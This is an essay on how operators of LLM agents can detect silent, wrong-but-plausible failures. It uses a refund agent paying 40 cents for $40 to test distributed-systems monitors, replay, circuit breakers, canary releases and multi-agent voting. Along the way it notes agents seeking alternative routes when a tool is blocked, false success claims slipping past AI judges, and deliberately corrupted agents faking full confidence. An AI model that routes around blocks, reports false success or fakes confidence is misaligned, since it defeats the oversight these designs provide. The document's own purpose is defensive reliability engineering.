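
SilentGuard's developers read the documentation of 84 operations in 13 public APIs and judged that 61 allowed some exact check. All 43 operations that search or list records allowed one, because the harness can test whether every returned record meets the requested conditions. Only 5 of the 16 operations that fetch a single record by its identifier allowed one. If such a lookup returns the wrong delivery date for a kettle, the harness may have nothing to compare it with.

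Other requirements depend on the meaning of the agent's reply. The agent that asks for a quiet room should also tell the guest that the hotel doesn't guarantee one, and it can phrase this in many ways. For such requirements, ThinkingBox asks a language model one narrow question about the reply and uses code to check the records. Answering that question is easier for the model than judging whether the whole job succeeded, because the evidence it needs is in the reply.

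When no program can recognize an error, the harness can at least require the agent to look for problems. *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* (Chen and Arifuzzaman) studies this approach in data preparation, where an unnoticed assumption can spoil an entire analysis. In one example, a file lists all the companies in a stock index in a single column, separated by commas. An agent that reads only the first company in each row produces a normal-looking table that tracks one company instead of the index.

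In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through a fixed loop of planning, running, verifying and resolving that included questions about hazards in the data. The share of relevant hazards it mentioned rose from about 74% to 90%, and its average task score rose by about a quarter. Most of the benefit came from the planning stage and fewer formatting mistakes in the submitted answers. Having the agent criticize and retry its finished work contributed only about 6% of the gain.

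The scoring program detected these caveats by searching for keywords, so a high score doesn't mean a reader would have understood the risk. For the kettle market report, such a loop might lead the agent to mention that two sources define "electric kettle" differently. The shop's owner would then have to decide whether the difference matters, since the software has no rule for rejecting the report.

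## Which monitoring designs from distributed systems carry over to agents?

Checks on individual results don't show whether an agent as a whole is still working. Engineers have long faced this problem in distributed systems, where several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. They designed many of their monitors for components that fail by stopping. Agents more often fail by returning something wrong, so some of these designs need changes to work for agents.

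### Heartbeats and failure detectors

A *heartbeat* is a short message that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If none arrives within a time limit, the monitor treats the component as crashed.

*Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) defines what a failure detector should achieve. In its model, each process (a running program) has a detector that lists the other processes it suspects of having crashed. Strong *completeness* means that every crashed process eventually stays on the list of every working process. *Accuracy* limits false suspicions, and in its strongest form no process is listed before it crashes. A detector needs both properties, because one that always suspects every process is complete but can't distinguish crashed processes from working ones.

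No detector can guarantee the strong form of both in an *asynchronous* system, where a message or a step of computation can take arbitrarily long. A process that has been silent for ten minutes may have crashed, or it may be about to answer. Detectors can adapt by removing a process from the list when its heartbeat arrives and giving it a longer time limit in future. In many practical systems, false suspicions then stop for long enough to let the work proceed.

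Agents have similarly unpredictable delays. A request may wait in the model provider's queue, or the model may spend much longer than usual on reasoning. If the harness gives up on a refund run after five minutes and starts another, but the first run was only slow, both may pay the customer. An older system called Isis dealt with false suspicions by forcing the suspected process to crash. A harness can do something similar by refusing further tool calls from the abandoned run, since it executes every call. It also has to check whether that run already sent a payment.

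Even a perfect failure detector would miss the error when an agent gives the customer 40 cents instead of $40, because the detector finds only crashed processes and the agent is still running and answering promptly. A reply can be as uninformative as a heartbeat. Wu's assistant answered every message for 13 hours with a code word meaning that nothing needed attention.

An operator can tie the heartbeat to finished work, for example by having the agent send one only when it closes a ticket. This would expose an agent that is active but stuck, though not one that closes tickets with the wrong amount.

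### Building a component that stops

A different approach is to stop wrong output from leaving the component. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. Ordinary computers don't do this, but *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) shows how to combine several of them to approximate such a processor.

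To withstand *k* failures, the design uses *k* + 1 copies of the program and 2*k* + 1 copies of the stored data, each set on separate computers. For one failure, that means two program copies and three storage copies. They work as follows:

1. The program copies carry out the same computation. Other processors can see the results only by reading the storage.
2. To save a result, each program copy sends a write request to all the storage copies. A Byzantine agreement protocol ensures that the working storage copies all receive the same request, even from a faulty sender.
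3. Each storage copy waits for a fixed time and then compares the requests. If it has one from every program copy and they are identical, it saves the value.
4. Otherwise, it saves nothing, tells the program copies to halt and sets a variable called *failed* to true. Any other processor can read this variable.

Two program copies are enough to detect one failure because the working copy won't send the same wrong request as the faulty one. Storage needs three copies so that readers can still take the majority value when one copy is faulty. If more components fail than the design is built to tolerate, the guarantee no longer holds.

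The design assumes that copies fail independently. Two runs of the refund agent would read the same outdated tool description and both request 40.00, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the error.

It also depends on working copies sending identical requests, which two runs of a language model often don't do. In Kraishan's trials, two runs without a planted fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a rule requiring identical end states would have halted more than a third of those pairs. A harness should therefore compare only the fields that matter, such as order number, recipient and amount, and ignore the wording of the email.

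Finally, the design needs synchronized clocks and a limit on message delays, or the storage copies could not tell a missing request from a late one. Sabel and Marzullo (1994), in *Simulating Fail-Stop in Asynchronous Distributed Systems*, prove that true fail-stop behavior is impossible without such limits. It would require working processes to detect every crash and never suspect a running process. Processes that could do both could always reach *consensus*, meaning agreement on a single value, but earlier work had proved that no deterministic method can guarantee consensus in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash.

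Sabel and Marzullo propose *simulated fail-stop* instead, which allows false suspicions but requires every suspected process to crash eventually. Further rules control the order in which processes detect failures. No process inside the system can distinguish it from a true fail-stop system, but someone outside may be able to. For example, two processes may both act as leader for a while without either detecting the other. If they were an abandoned refund run and its replacement, the customer could be refunded twice before the first run stopped. The harness therefore has to cut off the first run before starting the second.

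For agents, the most useful part of Schneider's design is the barrier between computing a result and releasing it. A harness can hold back a payment until it passes a check, and record any failure where other programs can read it. SilentGuard, which withholds unverified counts, works this way, but it checks them using an exact relation between several queries instead of a second copy of the agent.

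### Gray failure and what users experience

Monitoring can also fail by measuring in the wrong place. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service and concludes that most came from subtle faults rather than clean stops. It says a system has a *gray failure* when at least one of its users, whether a person or another program, detects a problem but the system's own monitor detects none.

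In one type of incident, faults such as a driver bug caused severe network problems in virtual machines. The monitor received the machines' heartbeats through a local route that bypassed the affected network, so nobody acted until a customer complained.

Automatic recovery can make a gray failure worse. In another incident, a storage server was running out of capacity, but a reporting bug hid this from the software that distributed data among the servers. The software kept sending the server data until it crashed, then did the same after it restarted. When the system finally removed the server, the others took on its load, and more of them failed in the same way. Similarly, an agent restarted with the same outdated tool description would repeat its mistake.

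Extra components can also increase exposure to gray failures. If a request sends *m* messages at random through *n* switches, the chance that it uses a given switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With 20 messages and four switches, this is 99.7%, so a single switch that silently loses data can delay almost every request. A long agent run has the same weakness if its 20 model calls go at random to four servers and one of them is misconfigured.

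Huang and colleagues recommend measuring something close to what users experience. For example, a cloud operator can time test messages sent between servers or combine reports from many machines. In the storage incident, the machines that used the storage recorded more errors before the storage service detected a problem. However, an operator can't measure every user's experience, and too many test messages could further burden a weakened system.

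Pandey and Singh discovered their gateway's missing conversation turns by measuring output quality. Their benchmark showed that the model kept to its assigned persona less well when many requests ran at once.

Measuring what users observe can miss silent agent failures. Huang and colleagues treat a case in which neither the monitor nor the user sees a problem as no failure. In the refund example, such a case can be a failure that the customer hasn't discovered yet, because the agent has promised $40. A customer surveyed right after the conversation would probably report being satisfied. The shop should instead measure outcomes, such as the amount that reached the customer, repeat complaints about the same order, and corrections by staff.

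### Watchdogs that perform real operations

A monitor can detect a problem before users run into it. In *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, Lou, Huang and Smith (2020) studied 100 failures in which server software lost some of its functions without crashing. In 48 of them, a function was stuck although the process could still answer heartbeats. In 71, the trigger was a particular environment, input or fault in another process, which tests before release can easily miss. The median time to diagnose a failure was more than six days.

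The tool OmegaGen generates *watchdogs*, small programs that run alongside the main one and repeat some of its operations. OmegaGen analyzes the source code and selects operations that are likely to fail in live use, such as writing to a disk. The watchdog performs these operations with copies of the main program's current data, and it writes to a test file in the same directory to avoid damaging real files. If an operation gets stuck, becomes unusually slow or produces an error, the watchdog reports it.

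In tests on reproductions of 22 real failures, the watchdogs detected 20, with a median detection time of 4.2 seconds. The best hand-written detector found 11.

However, Lou and colleagues describe the watchdogs as "in general ineffective on silent correctness errors", which made up 15 of the 100 failures they studied. They leave faulty logic mainly to tests before release, but distribution shift makes those tests less reliable for agents. In a later dissertation, Lou introduces a separate tool for silent failures, Oathkeeper, which draws on past failures.

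A watchdog for an agent needs a test task with a known answer. Once an hour, the shop could create a test order for a $40 kettle, ask the agent to refund it to an account the shop owns, and compare the payment record with the order. The first test after the switch to cents would show a refund of 40 cents instead of $40.

The test has to use the same model, tool descriptions and payment interface as real refunds. By default, OmegaGen replaces messages to other machines with a ping, which would show that the payment service is reachable but not how it interprets the number 40. A payment company's test environment could also be misleading if it still accepts dollars after the live service has switched units.

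The test jobs also need variety. If a fault affects one refund in 20 at random, 20 test jobs have about a 64% chance of encountering it (1 − 0.95^20). But if it affects only requests in Portuguese, tests in English will never find it. The shop could base its test jobs on recent requests, much as OmegaGen copies current data from the main program.

### Which arbitrary faults can others detect?

A more general approach is to keep evidence of what each component did and compare it with what the component should have done. In *The Fault Detection Problem* (2009), Haeberlen and Kuznetsov ask how far this can work when a faulty component may behave in any way. In their model, the components of a network sign their messages, so others can keep them as evidence. Each component is assigned an algorithm that determines its outputs and next state from its current state and inputs. A component is faulty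 if its behavior doesn't match that algorithm.

Other components can provably detect only two classes of fault. In a *commission fault*, a component sends messages that a correct component would never send. In an *omission fault*, it fails to send a message it should have sent. The messages are proof of a commission fault, but an omission can only be suspected in an asynchronous system, because the missing message might still arrive. Detecting omissions therefore takes more messages. With at most one faulty component, the working components may have to send seven messages for each original one to detect omissions, compared with three for commission faults.

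The other two classes are undetectable in this model. An *ambiguous* fault leaves evidence that something is wrong but not enough to identify the suspects. Suppose two components each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third, which adds them and sends the total to a fourth. If the fourth receives 23, at least one of the others must be faulty, but it can't tell which.

A *non-observable* fault leaves evidence that is fully consistent with correct behavior. Such a fault is provably undetectable because the faulty run looks identical to a correct run to the observers. A detector would have to raise an alarm only in the faulty run, despite having the same information in both.

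The same reasoning applies to any monitor, however capable, that reads only the refund agent's messages, because those messages would look the same if the service still used dollars.

### Replay when the model is not deterministic

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov's definition of correctness suggests auditing by *replay*. An auditor gives the logged inputs to a second copy of the program and compares its outputs with the originals. If the program is deterministic, any difference reveals a fault.

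Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a correct agent may produce different output when replayed, and a difference does not prove an error. Matching outputs can also both be wrong, since a second copy with the same outdated tool description would probably write 40.00 again.

An operator could make replay exact by logging the random numbers and reproducing the software and hardware conditions. Operators who use a provider's model rarely have that much control, but they can log the model's replies and replay only the harness, which is ordinary code, with those replies as inputs. This shows whether the harness executed the model's requests as written and passed on the tools' error messages. Engineers can also use it to test a repaired harness on old failures.

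A monitor can check the model itself against rules about permitted behavior instead of a single correct output. If the agent requests a refund above the price paid, the logged request proves a violation. If it doesn't answer a customer by the deadline, the harness can report a suspected omission.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) recommends recording every tool call and its returned values in a log that nobody can alter. If the harness writes this log, staff can see whether a wrong number came from a tool or first appeared in the agent's message.

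### Circuit breakers for repeated errors

A *circuit breaker* is software that sits between a program and a service it calls. It counts failed calls and, when there are too many, "opens" and rejects further calls immediately. After a pause, it allows a trial call and closes if that succeeds. The design assumes that software can recognize a failed call and that recent failures make another failure more likely.

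Repeated tool errors often meet these assumptions, and agents can make them worse by retrying. Pandey and Singh had 100 agents running in parallel when a model provider returned a temporary error. All the agents retried at the same fixed interval and exceeded the provider's rate limit each time, so 25% of requests failed permanently. Adding a random delay to each retry would spread out the load, and a circuit breaker would block most calls until the service recovered.

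The circuit breaker should count errors across all runs, since a single run may encounter only one or two. It should also sit outside the agent's retries, because retries at different layers multiply. If the harness tries every request three times and the model makes the same request three times, the service receives nine calls.

When the breaker opens, the harness should return a "service unavailable" error with instructions for what the agent should do next. But unlike most ordinary programs, an agent may look for another way to finish the job, such as issuing a voucher instead of a refund. If the shop doesn't want that, the harness has to block the alternative too.

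A standard breaker would not stop the 40-cent refunds, because the payment service reports success every time. The shop can fix this by counting failed checks as well as error messages. Suppose the harness compares each payment record with the order and stops all refunds after three mismatches in a row. If 1% of refunds normally mismatch for unrelated reasons, the chance that any given three in a row all mismatch is one in a million. After the switch to cents, the breaker would stop refunds once three customers had been underpaid.

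Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a similar mechanism for groups of agents. When one agent fails, the mechanism blocks every agent that depends on it, directly or indirectly. In their simulation of 17 agents, one failure blocked six others and left ten running. The simulation used no language models, and its outcome follows from the blocking rule, so it doesn't show how well the method would work in practice. The shop could still use the rule to pause an accounting agent that takes its figures from the refund agent's tickets.

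### Canary releases and new model versions

Operators replacing an agent's model can use a *canary release*, in which they send a small share of the work to the new version and compare it with the old one before expanding or withdrawing it. This limits how many people a bad version can harm, but only if the harm soon shows up in something the operators measure.

Crashes and delays usually appear quickly, but wrong answers can take much longer to find. Suppose a shop with 50 refunds a day gives 5% of them to a new version of its agent that gets 3% wrong. Even if staff check every result, they would need about 100 refunds, or 40 days, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake (1 − 0.97^100). The shop should therefore first test the new version on many jobs with known answers, then use the canary release to look for problems those tests missed.

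Another option is to give the new version copies of live requests without executing its tool calls. The old version's recorded tool results can replace real ones until the new version makes a call that the old one didn't. The recording has no result for that call, so the shop needs a simulated service to continue.

A canary release also requires control over when the model changes. If a provider replaces the model without changing its name, every customer may get the new version at once, with no old version left to compare it with. The shop should request a fixed version if the provider offers one. Otherwise, it can monitor the model's output probabilities for unannounced changes.

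A new model version can also invalidate the monitors. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a monitor that converts an agent's written reasoning into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. It averages the vectors from approved runs, at least 500 for the riskiest agents, and raises an alarm if the average of recent runs moves too far from that reference. A new model may express its reasoning differently, so the old average is no longer a valid reference. Narayanan and Nagaraj would then suspend the agent, discard the average and repeat the whole validation before using the agent again.

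That precaution is sensible for this monitor, but others may need less work. Advani's word-based classifiers still performed well on models outside their training data, as long as the tasks stayed the same. So the shop can test its existing monitor on some checked runs of the new version before deciding whether to rebuild the monitor. If the old model is still available, it can keep handling refunds in the meantime.

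Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their monitor only on artificial vectors, but they found that its alarm threshold should be based on groups of the same sizes the monitor will compare. The monitor compares the average of 500 approved runs with the average of 100 recent ones. An obvious way to set the threshold is to split the 500 approved runs in half and measure how much the two averages differ, but this caused false alarms for about 90% of unchanged high-risk agents because the average of only 100 runs varies more. Sampling groups of 500 and 100 instead fixed the problem.

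This kind of monitor also depends on the model writing out its reasoning, and Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output.

The table compares the designs by what they assume about failure and what has to change for agents.

| Design | What it assumes | Do agents meet the assumption? | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats and failure detectors | Components fail by crashing, and delays eventually become predictable enough | Only for crashed or stuck runs | Tie the signal to finished work, and cut off an abandoned run before replacing it |
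| Fail-stop by comparing copies | Copies fail independently, working copies send identical requests, and delays have a limit | Mostly not | Compare only the important details, and hold back actions until they pass a check |
| Measuring what users experience | Users notice failures that the monitor misses | Only partly, because a wrong answer can convince them | Measure what actually happened to users |
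| Watchdogs | Failures cause errors, blocking or delays | Often not | Run varied test jobs with known answers through the live system |
| Accountability and replay | Correct behavior follows a known, deterministic algorithm | The harness usually does, but the model doesn't | Replay the harness, and check the model's requests against rules |
| Circuit breakers | Software can recognize failures, and they occur in clusters | Yes for explicit tool errors, no for wrong results | Count failed checks across all runs, and block unwanted alternatives |
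| Canary releases | Operators control the change, and harm soon becomes measurable | Only with a fixed model version and checked outcomes | Test on known answers first, and recheck the monitors for each new version |

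## Does running several agents expose the errors of one?

A shop could give each refund request to several agents and compare their answers. Engineers have long used redundant components this way, and with language models an extra copy requires only another run. The method depends on the copies failing in different ways, but both programs and models often fail in the same way.

### Outvoting an error or reporting it

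A harness can use copies of an agent to *mask* errors by delivering the majority's answer, or to *detect* them by raising an alarm when the answers differ. Suppose three agents propose refunds of $40, $40 and $30 for a $40 kettle. A harness that masks errors pays $40, while one that detects them stops and passes the case to staff. As with stored data, two copies can reveal an error in one of them, but a third is needed to outvote it.

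Masking errors by majority vote can also hide a warning. If one of five agents checks the payment record and reports that customers are getting 40 cents, the other four outvote it. A harness that follows the majority should therefore record every dissent and alert staff when dissent becomes frequent.

In both cases, the agents should only propose the refund and the harness should pay it once.

### How many copies are enough?

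If at most *f* copies can be wrong, a majority vote needs 2*f* + 1 copies, so that the *f* + 1 correct ones outnumber the rest. That means three copies to tolerate one wrong copy and five to tolerate two. The rule assumes that correct copies give the same answer and that the program counting the votes is reliable.

Without a trusted counter, the copies have to agree among themselves. If they can fail only by crashing, 2*f* + 1 copies are again enough. Each decision needs *f* + 1 copies, and any two groups of that size share at least one member, which prevents conflicting decisions.

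Tolerating *f* Byzantine failures, in which a copy can send different messages to different recipients, requires 3*f* + 1 copies when message delays are unpredictable. Xu and Ounis (2026) explain in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* that with fewer, the faulty copies can lead two groups of working copies to settle on conflicting values. If one of three copies is faulty, each working copy must be able to decide after hearing from one other, since the third may never reply. The faulty copy can then send one working copy a vote for $40 and the other a vote for $30. With four copies, a decision can require three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two members, at least one of which is working and votes for only one value, so two values can't both get three votes.

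Most teams can let one harness count the votes, so they don't need the larger number. The larger number matters when agents belong to different companies that don't trust a common counter. Neither formula predicts how many copies will be wrong at once.

### The effect of a shared error

Suppose five agents each get 5% of tasks wrong, independently of one another. The chance that three or more are wrong on the same task is

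10 × 0.05^3 × 0.95^2 + 5 × 0.05^4 × 0.95 + 0.05^5 ≈ 0.12%.

This is the most often that a wrong answer could win a majority, because three wrong agents may also give three different answers.

Now suppose all five agents make the same mistake on 2% of tasks. Each agent still gets 5% wrong overall, so it errs independently on about 3.06% of the remaining tasks (0.03/0.98). The majority is then wrong on at most 2% + 0.98 × 0.027% ≈ 2.03% of tasks.

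| Five agents, each wrong on 5% of tasks | Independent errors | Same error on 2% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority | at most 0.12% | at most 2.03% |
| All five give the same wrong answer | at most 0.00003% | 2.00% |
| At least one agent disagrees | about 22.6% | about 14.1% |

Voting still helps in the second case, since one agent alone would be wrong on 5% of tasks. But wrong majorities are about 17 times as frequent as with independent errors, and almost all are unanimous, so an alarm triggered by disagreement would miss them. The agents also disagree less often, which could give the shop false confidence. Adding agents wouldn't solve the problem, because even a thousand would still share the error on 2% of tasks.

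### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a voter compares the outputs. The idea came from redundant hardware, where physical parts wear out more or less independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that design faults in software are not necessarily independent.

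Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently, using 27 versions written from one specification at two universities. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded systems. Individual versions were extremely reliable, but Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, report that several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independent errors "does not hold" for this program.

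Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the experiment's two designers answered that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Their result therefore doesn't show that diverse versions are useless. If two programs each fail independently on one input in a thousand, both fail on one in a million. If their failures are somewhat dependent, the joint failure rate is higher but can still be well below one in a thousand. The University of Washington lecture slide *Probably not* describes the likely benefit as additive rather than multiplicative.

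The other objection was that *N* versions cost about *N* times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people have begun to experiment with many versions again. If the same model writes all of these versions, they may be even less independent than those of 1986.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

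Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

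More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, since two models that both give the right answer would then count as making the same error. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others. Still, the trend gives no reason to expect better models to fail more independently.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct label. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was equivalent to, Kohli used the formula *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*), where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 were equivalent to 2.2 independent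 votes. The panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member.

Kohli's counts also show how well disagreement works as an alarm. The judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 29 of those verdicts were wrong, whereas independent judges would have made almost no unanimous errors. The majority was wrong on 280 items, so an alarm on any disagreement would have caught about 251 of those errors, or 90%. But it would have gone off on 681 items, and the majority was right on about 430 of those. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so tasks with clearer answers should cause fewer alarms.

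Two models can also both be wrong while giving different answers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a large group failed on the same problem, which limits how accurate any vote among them can be. All 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. All 18 models tested on hard programming problems failed on the same 7.9%, though that is only 5 of 63 problems.

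On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each one correctly when the questions were multiple choice, but when Chen removed the options, all the models failed on the same 10 (12.7%). With four options and dozens of models, one is likely to pick the right answer by luck. An agent that writes its own tool calls has no options to pick from, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often agents fail together.

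### Does it help to mix models?

Running one model several times is the cheapest form of replication, but also the least diverse. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed results in which models answered each question 50 times. On 77% of difficult science questions, OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller version that reasoned step by step was wrong on 28% of the questions where its answers agreed that often. A preliminary check of three newer Claude models found similar overconfidence.

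Combining answers from different models works somewhat better than combining several answers from one model, if the models are about equally accurate. In one of Chen's tests, three answers from a mix of similarly accurate models beat three from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But when Chen combined models regardless of quality, the majority vote on hard questions was on average 10 points less accurate than the best model in each trio, because weaker models outvoted the stronger one.

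Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing models from different families may achieve little. They study *false agreement*, in which two models both accept a false claim. If the models do this at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

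If two models each accept 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.25% of the time. This rises to about 1.5% with a correlation of 0.26 and about 2.0% with a correlation of 0.36. In one set of tests, which read the models' judgments from their internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. The measured rate of false agreement fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another way of reading the same activity, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A partner from another family may make more mistakes, which can cancel the benefit of lower correlation.

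Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For the models' text answers, this test caught between 30% and 78% of false agreements. It misses consistent errors, as when two agents both say that the payment service uses dollars and deny that it uses cents.

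None of these studies includes the strongest models of December 2026.

### When a change misleads every agent

Correlations measured on a benchmark can't show how models will behave after the environment changes. In the earlier calculation, the agents shared an error on 2% of tasks. When the payment service switches to cents, that share can jump to 100% of refunds. The outdated tool description misleads all five agents, so they vote unanimously whether they run on one model or five. This is the worst case for replication because almost every task fails and disagreement doesn't increase.

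The 27 programs had a similar weakness. Programmers wrote them separately but from the same specification, so a mistake in it could have ended up in every program.

Other shifts affect some models more than others. If customers start writing in Portuguese, a weaker model may misinterpret requests that a stronger one handles correctly. The models' outputs would then disagree more often, which would warn staff.

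To catch the change to cents, the shop has to give its agents different information. One agent could propose the refund from the customer's email and the tool description. A second could receive only the order and the payment record, and state how much the customer received. Its answer would reveal the 40-cent payment. The second agent should not see the first agent's closing message, since AI judges that read such messages often missed false claims of success. For a refund, the harness's final check makes the same comparison with less computation. A second agent is more useful when the records are hard to compare, such as a contract and an invoice.

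### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes voting as a way to reduce errors. Its system divides a job into small steps and runs each step five times, on models such as GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash. If no answer gets at least 60% of the votes, the system adds more runs, up to a total of 13. The paper reports that voting reduces the error rate per step from 5% to 0.11% with five runs, and to 3.4 per million with 13.

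The paper misleadingly calls wrong answers "crash faults", but its 2*f* + 1 copies are enough for a majority vote if the vote counter can be trusted. Its weakness is the assumption that agents err independently and rarely give the same wrong answer.

The reported error rates appear to be calculated from that assumption, not counted from actual mistakes, since, according to an appendix, they follow directly from the binomial formula. For 13 agents, the formula actually gives about 1 error per million, while 3.4 per million is the manufacturing target the system is named after. If five agents each erred independently on 5% of steps, two or more would be wrong on only 2.3% of steps. But the paper reports contested votes on about 11% of steps, so some of those steps were probably ambiguous or harder than assumed.

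The paper also gives a formula for the error rate when errors are correlated, (1 − *ρ*) × (error rate with independence) + *ρp*. It uses a correlation *ρ* of 0.08 between different model families and an error rate *p* of 5% for each agent, so the second term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million. Adding agents doesn't reduce that term. Reaching 3.4 errors per million would require a correlation below 0.00007, but the paper concludes that the system can tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99.

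To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 3.4 per million, the shop would need to check about 880,000 steps and find no mistakes. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue more generally that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence for systems that must almost never fail.

The paper acknowledges that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share. Its most useful result for designing agents that fail loudly comes from a support ticket about a security problem. The agents split three to two over the problem's severity, and the split prompted a human review even though further votes had settled the question.

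### Designs based on Byzantine fault tolerance

Other designs give some agents more influence than others. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an agent adopts a neighbor's answer if the neighbor is more confident, and the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence. In one version, a small classifier trained on right and wrong answers estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. When every agent was connected to every other and six of the seven were faulty, all seven ended with the right answer on every question.

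This only seems to break the classical rule that seven copies tolerate at most two Byzantine faults, because that rule covers faulty components that can do anything, including claim high confidence. The experiment's result depended on the one correct agent being recognizably more confident than the rest. The researchers also used only ten questions per dataset and chose ones that strong models got right and weak models got wrong, which excluded the errors that strong models share.

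*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested a group of seven agents in which one gave wrong answers and always reported full confidence. With the confidence-weighted method, the agents' average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3% when the group was fully connected. The false confidence was deliberate, but an overconfident model could have a similar effect by accident.

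The paper's alternative, *Self-Anchored Consensus*, has each agent score its neighbors' answers itself. The agent discards up to *F* answers that score below its own, starting with the lowest, then revises its answer using the rest. In the same test, average accuracy stayed at 69.5%. The method guarantees that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the guarantee covers only scores that the agents assign themselves, so if most agents misread the refund's unit, they may give the one correct answer the lowest score and discard it. The procedure also always produces an answer, so it doesn't tell users when the agents are unsure.

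Xu and Ounis's protocol groups agents by verdict and, if too few agree, returns an *abort* with a reason. In their tests, ten agents running on GPT-4o-mini judged 50 claims about climate, and two of the ten gave deliberately corrupted answers. Under the strictest rule, which required the winning verdict to have at least five votes and a lead of at least three, the protocol returned a verdict for 72% of claims and aborted on the rest. Every verdict it returned matched the most common view among the honest agents.

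An answer that matches the honest agents' can still be wrong. The honest agents' most common verdict differed from the dataset's label on 14 of the 50 claims, partly because some labels went beyond the evidence the agents received.

The original protocol also had a flaw that is easy to repeat. The honest agents split five to three on one claim, and the two corrupted agents joined the minority to create a tie. A fixed tie-breaking rule then selected the minority's verdict, and the protocol certified it instead of aborting, which would have signaled the disagreement.

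### Comparing answers in free text

Agents' votes are easy to count when each answer is a number or a label. But two agents can describe the same refund in different words, and an exact comparison would then raise a false alarm.

*The Six Sigma Agent* converts each answer into a vector, called an embedding, and groups answers whose embeddings are similar enough. This puts "$5M" and "$5,000,000" together, but it may also group "refunded 40 dollars" with "refunded 40 cents" because their wording is nearly identical. The harness would then count a disagreement as agreement.

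Xu and Ounis measured how serious this problem is by creating corrupted answers that kept the right verdict but changed the reasoning, for example by extending a claim from one period to another. The system accepted answers within 0.65 of the center of the honest agents' answers. Half of the honest answers were within 0.53, but one in ten was beyond 0.99. The typical distance for corrupted answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.85, depending on the kind of corruption. A threshold loose enough to keep 90% of the honest answers would therefore also admit most of the corrupted ones.

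A simple comparison of words did better than embeddings. It measured how many of an answer's words also appeared in most of the other answers, and separated corrupted from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.98, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for embeddings. Embedding models learn to ignore differences in wording, but here the error was in a small change in wording. However, the word comparison treats the majority as the standard, so it can't detect an error that most agents share.

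Requiring a stricter output format may help more than improving the comparison method. In a pilot with eight tasks, a stricter format reduced the variation among honest answers about twentyfold. The refund agents could enter the important details in separate fields for code to compare. One field should give the unit, because otherwise two answers of "40" would match even if one agent meant dollars and the other meant cents.

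Agents writing the kettle market report can reasonably choose different topics and reach different conclusions, so voting on the whole text would make little sense. The harness can instead compare specific facts that appear in several reports, such as a manufacturer's annual sales, and send conflicting figures back for checking. If all the agents copied a figure from the same outdated web page, they would still agree, so each fact also needs a field for its source.

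## What should happen after a failure is signaled, and what do false alarms cost?

After a check fails or several agents disagree, the harness still has to deal with the unfinished task, such as a customer's refund. Each of the usual responses can do damage of its own.

| Response | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
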